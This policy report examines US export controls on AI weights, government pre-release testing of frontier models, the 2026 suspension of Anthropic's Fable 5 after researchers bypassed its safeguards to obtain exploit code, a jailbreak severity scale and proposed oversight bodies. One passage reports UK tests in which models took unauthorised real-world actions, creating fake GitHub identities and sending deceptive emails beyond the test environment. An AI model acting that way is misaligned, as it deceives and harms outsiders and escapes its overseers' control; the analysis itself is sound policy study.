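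The Biden administration extended export controls to AI models themselves in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. Its new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computer operations. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would by default refuse applications for most destinations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* reports that BIS did not believe any model met the criteria yet.

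BIS avoided one mistake of the encryption years by not requiring American companies to get a licence for something weaker than what anyone could download. The entry did not cover published weights, or closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one. But BIS measured power only by the number of training operations. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer have needed a licence, even if it was far better at finding software flaws. A smaller specialist model for cyberattack would never have been covered.

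The rule also extended US jurisdiction to weights that foreign companies trained on certain US-controlled chips. When a US cloud provider rented out computing power for training a large model, BIS would in some cases presume that the provider was exporting the finished weights, as National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains.

The rule had little chance to work. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. But Commerce had only told its staff not to enforce the rule. GAO concluded a year later that it was still legally in effect, because Commerce had not gone through the procedure for repealing it.

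BIS completed the repeal with the chip rule of November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rule removed both 4E091 and the provision on foreign-made weights. The control list now has no entry for AI model weights, but the government still controls the chips that developers use for training and has claimed the power to restrict a particular model by letter. Companies could plan around the old 10²⁶ threshold, although it was a poor measure of danger. Without a threshold to check, a developer can no longer work out in advance whether its next model will need a licence.

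### Is using a model from abroad an export?

If Anthropic sent Fable 5's weights to a server in Germany, it would clearly be exporting them. When a customer in Germany uses the model over the internet, the weights can stay in the United States, and only prompts and responses cross the border. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees the unsettled question behind the Fable 5 dispute as whether this remote use is also an export.

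BIS used to hold that renting out computing power was not an export, because the user received no goods, software or technology. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the agency restrict access through the cloud, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS thought it needed a new law, and doubts whether it had the authority to impose all of its November rule without one. BIS now also says that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rentals, and it is asking companies that broke them to report themselves, though some may have relied on its earlier advice.

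In that case, BIS at least has a physical export to regulate. A chip in a Malaysian data centre has left the United States, so the government can attach conditions to its use. There is no such export when a model runs in Virginia for a user in Berlin, because neither the chips nor the weights have left the country.

The government could instead treat a model's answers as exports. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which arguably includes some model output. Complete instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. On that theory, though, most conversations would need no licence, and a classifier that reliably blocked the dangerous answers would remove much of the reason to bar all foreign users.

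The June letter to Anthropic did not rely on that theory. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter named the models but did not mention particular outputs. It adds that BIS has previously said that the mere possibility of access to technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce instead cited its power over emerging technologies and the rule on military intelligence. Those powers may cover the weights, but the department still has to show that a customer who never receives the weights is receiving an export.

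Even with firm legal authority, a nationality rule would be hard to apply. An email address does not reveal a user's citizenship, and many people reach a model indirectly, through software their employer has connected to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to trace which of their tools call a restricted model and which foreign employees can use them. The hospital could have to cut off the Indian researcher it hired to protect its systems, but an American thief could still use the model with a colleague's password.

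### Models beyond the reach of a licence

Export controls have the least power over models with published weights, which are also the hardest for developers to screen. Published software is now largely exempt, so a company that releases a model's weights to everyone online generally needs no licence. A company that sells supervised access to a similar model might get a letter from the Commerce Department. The law therefore places a heavier burden on developers that keep control of their models and can still filter requests and close accounts.

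The government can revoke a licence to stop future shipments, but it cannot recover copies that people have already downloaded. It also has no other check at home. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August, citing people briefed at the White House, that the administration's voluntary testing framework covers only closed models.

Foreign developers can publish or sell their own models without US permission. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States would have claimed authority over some of those models because of the chips used to train them, but the rule was dropped. The United States can still make training slower and more expensive for foreign rivals by restricting chips. However, it cannot use a chip licence to make a foreign company vet its users or refuse a request for an exploit. Publishing a trained model also takes far fewer chips than training it.

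### How much is a delay worth?

Supporters of export controls can reply that delaying the spread of a capability is useful even if controls can't prevent it. If open-weight models reach the level of the best closed ones some months later, defenders can use those months to prepare. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, said in 2024 that closed models are good indicators of what open ones may later be able to do. Defenders can therefore use tests of a closed model to learn about attacks that will later be possible with no developer watching.

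The argument is strongest for software flaws, which the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found in large numbers. But finding a flaw protects a hospital only after someone writes a patch and the hospital installs it. Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders take two months to find a flaw, the software's maker takes one month to fix it and hospitals take three months to install the patch. An open-weight model released after six months would come too late to help attackers exploit the flaw, but if it were released after three months, they could use it against any hospital that had not yet installed the patch.

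Even that calculation may overstate how much the delay helps. Once a patch is public, attackers can work backwards from it to find the flaw, perhaps with a weaker model they already have. The delay is most useful while a flaw is still secret. After that, a hospital gains more from faster patching than from tighter export controls.

Biological vulnerabilities can't be patched like software. If governments don't use a six-month delay to prepare, the same attack becomes possible six months later. They could stockpile treatments, improve disease surveillance or require DNA suppliers to screen orders, but these measures are slow. The US, for example, missed its deadline for a new framework on DNA screening.

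A delay also harms defenders abroad. Glasswing's partners include foreign operators of essential services, and attackers who break into one country's software can often use the same flaw in another. A worldwide licence requirement would delay those operators along with hostile states. The government could reduce that harm with an exception for defensive work, as it did for security research in 2021, provided that a foreign operator, such as a German hospital, could quickly find out whether it qualified.

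## How have governments screened frontier models so far?

Before a government can restrict a dangerous model, it has to find out what the model can do. The United States and the United Kingdom have each had an office for this since 2023. Both offices need developers' consent to test models before release.

### The government's testers

The US office, now CAISI, began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, but its main work stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It tests models for skills that could help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. According to MeriTalk, it announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

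On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before and after release and allow work in classified settings, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what the model can do, which is roughly what someone who stole the weights could get out of it. Testing the model with its safeguards on shows how hard an ordinary customer would have to work to get the same help. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations, giving CAISI expertise that the Commerce Department lacks.

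The office is small for this job. If it did all 40 evaluations after its first agreements, it completed about two a month. At that rate, spending its entire budget of $10 million a year on evaluations would provide roughly $400,000 for each. In June Anthropic offered government partners a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, and technical staff to work with the evaluators. That would help, but the government would be relying on a developer's computers and experts to judge the developer's product.

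CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post after four days because White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. He had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. If the government rules out people who have worked for leading developers, it will exclude many of those who know best how to test these models. Tom's Hardware notes that Congress had not given the office a permanent legal basis by May, so an administration could reorganise it or shut it down fairly easily.

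The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times CAISI's budget but no more power to demand access to a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's expertise but stresses that it is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee it access to models before release.

In tests in July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off important cyber classifiers. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI traced the actions to a few connected behaviours but did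 not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets.

Nobody had told the models to do this, so it wasn't misuse. But it shows that a government laboratory can endanger outsiders too when it tests a model without safeguards. AISI is now building network controls and real-time monitoring.

### A filter built with secret knowledge

Developers need the government's help most with nuclear weapons. US law keeps much of the information about weapon design secret, so a company can't lawfully collect the most dangerous facts and test whether its model can output them. It could write its own list of forbidden subjects, but it might omit important ones and have no way of finding out.

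The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. It then gave the company a list of indicators for separating worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff could use it without seeing the secrets behind it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on several hundred artificial prompts.

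When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it reported about 96% accuracy in these preliminary tests. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. But the test was small, so it can't rule out some false alarms. If 100 of the prompts were harmless, for example, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3%. Real users may also phrase things in ways that artificial prompts don't cover.

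The method let NNSA contribute its knowledge without reading customers' conversations or giving Anthropic clearance to see weapon designs. It should work less well for cyberattacks, because much of the knowledge is public and a company can't tell from a list of indicators whether the hospital's researcher has permission to break into a server. It seems more promising for biology, where governments also hold some secret information about weapons, although ordinary research overlaps with dangerous work much more there than in nuclear weapon design.

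### Thirty days of access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 to make the government's early access to frontier models more regular. Developers can ask officials whether a model under development is covered before they offer it for a 30-day review. The review period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware).

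The White House order leaves gaps. Its classified benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, while NIST is only consulted, although a month earlier Commerce had presented NIST's CAISI as the industry's main contact for testing.

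The third gap is the meaning of "voluntary." The order's disclaimer about compulsory licensing does not stop officials from restricting a model under another law. It also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it builds a substantial apparatus for reviewing models before release.

The order requires secrecy for the benchmark and its threshold but not for the detailed framework, which officials finished in August and kept private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

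Nolan reconstructed some of the framework's contents from press reports and a person familiar with a briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Companies should submit models as close to launch as possible. Officials from several parts of the administration would review them in secure environments that log all access, and the company's own employees might have limited use of the model during the review.

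Officials learn more about what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model. But if they find a serious weakness in the fourth week, the developer has to choose between a rushed repair and a late launch. Testing an earlier version would leave more time for repairs, but the developer might then change the model so much that the results no longer applied.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", while Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the screening in public. Some companies that publish their models' weights fear that excluding open-weight models from the framework will push customers towards closed models, which would look government-approved.

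Keeping the benchmark's questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to score below the threshold. But this doesn't justify secrecy about who makes the decision, how long they have, or how a company can challenge the decision.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, a week after the order. Before the release, testers from the US government, AISI and private organisations helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic warned at launch that it could not rule out narrower jailbreaks.

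Amazon researchers got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a directive under export control law on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive required Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

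The directive was aimed at foreigners and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Americans lost access to Fable 5 too. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

#### The case for the directive

The government's letter cited national security powers without detailing the concern, but the circumstances suggest it had a reasonable case. Anthropic describes the model underlying both products as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using those abilities. Within three days of the launch, officials had evidence that someone had bypassed the safeguards, and they could not yet know whether the same method would unlock something worse. Unlike an attack on a power grid, a suspension could be reversed later.

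The exploit code also supports the government's case. Anthropic's 12 June statement described the findings as a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention the code, but its longer account of 30 June did. Exploit development is on Anthropic's own list of high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. The company considers this instance a borderline case involving routine defensive work, but officials seeing it for the first time had some grounds to disagree.

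#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complied but called the directive a misunderstanding. It argued that the report revealed nothing attackers couldn't get elsewhere. If its later tests on other models are accurate, the suspension deprived defenders of a useful tool and kept very little from attackers.

Anthropic also objected more broadly that every developer's safeguards are open to narrow jailbreaks. It argued that if one such finding were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no company could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In this case, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

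The procedural complaint is the stronger one, because it holds even if officials were right about the danger. A company cannot fix a weakness quickly if nobody tells it exactly what the weakness is. The restriction also suited the problem badly, because an American citizen could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreigner. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, so a bypass of Fable 5's filters was a weak reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, unless the government had a separate concern about the foreign partners.

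#### The way back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organisations that, according to GovConWire, operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign partners had to wait. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the directive, and that customers began to get Fable 5 back the next day.

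CAISI tested the versions of Anthropic's safeguards from before and after the company added its new classifier. If Anthropic's account of the verdict is right, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the suspension. CAISI and the bureau that runs export controls are both part of the Commerce Department, so the department could have asked CAISI before sending the letter, but it is unclear whether it did.

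CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement with Commerce to bring the models back with new guardrails. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is odd because an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any system of permits.

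Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Besides notifying officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, it will investigate them quickly and let the government test the new safeguards. It will take part in the government's clearinghouse for software flaws as well.
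- It will set up teams and reserve computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared voluntary standard for security and testing.

The commitment on misuse comes closest to the reporting duties of banks and online platforms, but it is much looser. Anthropic decides which patterns are significant, and it has promised to report them quickly but set no deadline. It has not promised to report individual customers. Some of the commitments continue work that was already under way, so it is hard to say how much the government gained from the suspension. The commitments don't bind any other developer.

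### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute was partly about severity. Anthropic has since published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a scale it is developing with other companies. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. If each level were four times as serious as the last, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

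Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. As a harmless example, suppose the hospital's researcher finds that an odd phrasing gets a blocked model to tell her whether a web server still accepts outdated encryption. Free scanning tools give the same answer, and someone has already posted the phrasing on a public forum.

| Criterion | What it measures | The researcher's jailbreak |
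|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, because free scanners can do the same |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | Low, because it helps with only one simple check |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to use the technique in an attack | High, if it works on the first try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Full score, because it is already public |

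The jailbreak is rated CJS-0 because a score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment, however easy and well known the technique is. Without that rule, it might have received a higher rating than a secret, difficult jailbreak that gave attackers a new ability.

If the same phrasing got the model to find a serious flaw that no other tool could detect, the capability gain would be above zero and all four scores would count. Assessors could then raise the total, for instance because a fix was unlikely soon, but could not lower it. This makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result, at least once it has chosen the scores.

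The baseline for capability gain changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have been dangerous if it had found the flaw before any other tool could, but finding it today would score zero because every scanner now detects it. The rating of an unchanged jailbreak can therefore fall as other models improve.

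The outcome of a case can therefore depend on the choice of baseline. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique in Amazon's report added nothing to what other models offered and would score zero. Commerce might have compared it with a narrower set of tools, or worried that an early failure meant there would be others. The scale mostly rates the technique itself, so it could miss the risk of further failures. An independent assessor would be better placed than the developer to choose the baseline.

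The draft also doesn't specify when a government should act. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. An agreement could similarly tie government action to severity levels, such as a written warning at CJS-2 and a temporary suspension only at CJS-4, though biology would need its own scale.

### Is Washington holding back releases?

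Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules for frontier AI, claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

The part about criteria is well supported. The threshold for a covered model is classified, the framework is unpublished, and the Fable 5 letter did not explain the concern in detail. Nolan's source says even companies at the briefing did not get a clear definition of a national security risk.

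The evidence for "regularly" is much weaker. ARI names no models where it makes the claim. The one well-documented case is the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when the government intervened after release. But it decided which organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, so in practice it controlled access to a frontier model for those weeks.

ARI could still be right about cases that nobody has made public. A company that delays a launch at an official's request has little reason to announce it, particularly if it hopes for a quick review of its next model. The 30-day review that companies have accepted may also cause some delays. Officials could settle the matter without revealing the benchmark by publishing how many models they reviewed, how long each review took and how many releases they asked companies to change or postpone.

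The present arrangement may last. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that President Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, although some industry leaders have asked for it.

### Three attempts at legal powers

The European Union has gone further than the United States or Britain in giving officials powers over frontier models. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computer operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

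The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could have used these powers to obtain the evidence about a disputed jailbreak without waiting for the developer to volunteer it.

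But the Act doesn't make developers wait for permission before a release, so the Commission may not examine a model until people are already using it. The Commission also has no intelligence service of its own, and national security remains the responsibility of the member states. It can therefore compel a developer to provide access to a model but may lack the classified knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. In the US, the NSA and NNSA have that knowledge but can test a model only if its developer consents.

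Australia announced its own plan on 10 November 2026. AI agents from OpenAI had infiltrated an Australian government health website, and the government considered the company's disclosure inadequate. A new regulator would enforce six duties, with technical help from the country's AI Safety Institute. Frontier developers would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
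- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- report incidents to the government rapidly;
- publish a safety and security framework;
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes.

Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the plan has no draft law or start date and doesn't define a frontier AI company. The plan also doesn't mention limits on how the government could use a company's incident report against it in enforcement. A parliamentary committee had recommended extending such limits to encourage early reporting, and the government has separately agreed to explore them. Without them, a company might delay its report until its lawyers had prepared a defence.

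In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the law on 18 November. Several directly concern misuse screening. The government has no statutory right to test a model and no power to halt a deployment. There is also no independent check of developers' safety claims and no compulsory incident reporting. The committee also wants stronger safeguards before a developer publishes a model's weights.

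The committee argues that the government, answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. AISI can inform that decision, but a developer that disagrees with its findings can currently release the model anyway. New powers would have limited effect because most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China. Britain could set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but it could not easily stop someone abroad from publishing the weights.

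| | United States (federal) | United Kingdom | European Union | Australia (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials insist on testing a model? | No, developers volunteer | No, developers volunteer | Yes | Yes, through independent evaluation |
| Must developers report serious AI incidents? | No general duty | No general duty | Yes | Yes |
| Can officials stop a release? | Through export controls, case by case | No specific power | They can restrict or withdraw a model | Not stated |

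### What a government test is worth

Government testers can compare rival models in a way no developer can. CAISI has agreements with five leading American companies, so it could try the same dangerous task on each company's unreleased model and find out whose safeguards are weakest. Because CAISI has no product to sell, a developer's claim that a jailbreak adds nothing new would be much more persuasive if CAISI published the comparison.

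But even a good test before release can miss weaknesses. Fable 5's safeguards held up well against thousands of hours of attack by several teams, yet within three days of launch the government had a report of a way around some of them. After a release, many more people attack a model than any government could employ, and the developer keeps changing its filters in response. Officials therefore need to repeat their tests and receive reports of new jailbreaks for as long as the model is on sale.

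Testers also don't see most of what users do. Agencies could ask developers for all their traffic, but would then have to store and search millions of people's private conversations. A government does better to test the developer's account monitoring, perhaps by having testers pose as attackers without warning, as GAO did when it sought help with physical attacks.

A legal right of access would help most when a developer refuses to cooperate, and less when the office lacks the staff to use it. If CAISI had to test 20 models a year and repeat each test four times after release, it would need 100 evaluations a year, about four times its recent rate. Congress could grant the right in a single sentence of law, but hiring the testers would take much longer, and many would have to come from the companies they would be testing.

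## Which bodies have been proposed or begun for frontier AI?

In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body for frontier AI. He argued that it could match the salaries developers offer, which a government office can rarely do. Other proposals would give the testing to a federal agency that can block a release, or to government-licensed private assessors. The White House has so far gone no further than a voluntary pact.

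### A standards body for developers

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis predicts that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, is "probably only a few short years away". He therefore wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026, according to TechCentral. It would test frontier models for dangerous skills in cyberattack and biology, and for deception and other risks from models that act on their own. Independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

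Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could block a release only after the government made the tests compulsory. The tests would apply to open and closed models from any country, but not to start-ups or academic systems.

Until the tests became compulsory, Hassabis would rely partly on prestige to persuade companies to join, because only an important developer would have a model worth testing. That might attract companies that expect to pass, but it gives those that expect to fail little reason to join.

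The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August but remains DeepMind's chair and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

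Google had proposed a similar body less than three weeks before Hassabis did. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) called for a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), an independent body with government oversight. New Project Media's *POLICY* lists the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as possible supervisors. FARO would write benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and verify that developers met its standards before they released their most advanced models.

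Hassabis's body would test models itself, whereas FARO would check audits done by others. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes those audits as voluntary. Checking an audit takes fewer people and computers than testing a model. But FARO would depend on what the auditors told it, much as FINRA's examiners depended on what Madoff's firm told them.

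Neither body seems likely to have prevented the suspension of Fable 5. TechCentral expects that Hassabis's plan would have replaced the sudden directive with a published test and an orderly process for repairing flaws. The repair process would have helped more than the test, because Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards even though government testers had examined the model before its release. But the government would keep its export-control powers, so officials could ignore the agreed process and issue another directive.

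### How the plan lost its federal supervisor

For a few weeks the US government seemed likely to adopt the idea. In April, a contributor to Lawfare had proposed a federally supervised body modelled on FINRA. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. A regulator seemed close enough that *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, discussed how to design one. Nguyen had been the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi the chief AI adviser at NIST.

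Under this plan the SEC would have supervised the new body. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) seems to go too far in calling the SEC the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. The federal energy regulator supervises the body that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid, which Google cites as another model. The SEC has long experience of supervising FINRA, but none of judging whether an AI model could help someone to build a biological weapon.

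The White House drafted an executive order. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. The two explanations are compatible, but both come from one report by the technology news site The Information, which relied on unnamed sources.

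The three companies continued without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. On 24 September, The Information reported a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a launch date at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. SAFA does not appear to have launched by 4 December 2026.

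SAFA would have four main tasks:

- It would support outside testing of models before release.
- It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would work out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made.
- It would accredit independent auditors.

In September the working group had not decided whether SAFA would also test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for the job and wanted to supplement its tests. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment. It was not expected to include Meta or many open-weight developers at first, which would leave out many of the models for which testing before release matters most. Those developers might be included once their models were capable enough.

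Without the federal supervisor, SAFA would resemble the DNA makers' consortium more than FINRA, unless its founders give it other powers. The law requires brokers to belong to FINRA, so a broker it expels can no longer trade, whereas a developer that left SAFA could apparently go on selling its models. No agency would have to approve SAFA's rules.

SAFA would also overlap with an existing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* lists support for standards as one of the group's three mandates. A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding another institution. SAFA could justify its existence by doing what the Forum does not, such as refusing to accredit a careless auditor.

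### An agency that can block a release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June for a government body with much more power. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the agency could block model releases from the day it began work. Hassabis would withhold that power until the tests had been shown to work. In the meantime, Amodei's agency could stop a dangerous model, but it could also stop a harmless one because of an unproven test.

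Anthropic has since shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress that would give officials less freedom to act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft that would turn the company's June policy framework into law. The framework would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget is above $1 billion. They would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.

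Under the bill, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

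This threshold would rule out many cases. A jailbreak that helped an attacker shut down one hospital would probably cause far less than $1 billion in damage and might injure fewer than 50 people. A jailbreak that worked against hundreds of hospitals could qualify, and Commerce could act before an attack. The government would probably have failed to get an order in June under this threshold, based on the evidence Anthropic has published about Fable 5. Anthropic therefore has a clear interest in the threshold, but a judge would at least have made officials explain what the danger was.

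Like Anthropic and Google, OpenAI published a framework for federal governance in June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. The forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that didn't comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Losing access would be a strong penalty, but it might also cut off hospitals in a country whose government had refused to cooperate.

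For now, government screening in the United States consists mostly of CAISI's voluntary tests. In May the administration was considering a requirement that new models get clearance before release, according to reports cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The executive order that followed in June expressly did not authorise such a requirement.

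### Private assessors and protection from lawsuits

A government that can't hire enough testers could license private ones, often called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, set out one version of this approach in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

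In Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses several private bodies. A developer can choose one, accept its standards and regular audits, and earn a certificate. In exchange, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model cannot sue the developer. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly or deceitfully. The government can withdraw the licence of a private body that ignores its clients' failures.

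Suppose an attacker uses a certified developer's model to hack a hospital. The hospital could sue the attacker if he were found, but it could sue the developer only if the developer had behaved very badly. It would have given up a possible source of compensation in return for a lower chance of an attack. That is a good exchange only if certified developers screen better than they would under the threat of lawsuits.

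Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer sees a 1% chance each year of having to pay $5 billion over a customer's misuse. Protection would be worth $50 million a year to it, which might lead it to join and to look for a lenient assessor.

| Yearly gain or cost to the developer | Strict assessor | Lenient assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from lawsuits | $50 million | $50 million |
| Assessor's fee | −$10 million | −$10 million |
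| Safeguards that the assessor demands | −$20 million | −$5 million |
| Net gain | $20 million | $35 million |

The developer gains from either certificate, but it gains $15 million more from the lenient assessor's. If assessors compete for clients, the strict one will lose business unless it lowers its standards. Something like this happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit rating agencies took fees from issuers of mortgage securities and gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

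The risk of the lenient assessor losing its licence works against this, because its clients would then lose their protection. In the example, the developer would prefer the strict assessor if it thought the chance of that was above 30%, since 30% of $50 million is $15 million. But 30% is a high chance, and a government might hesitate to remove the protection of several leading developers at once.

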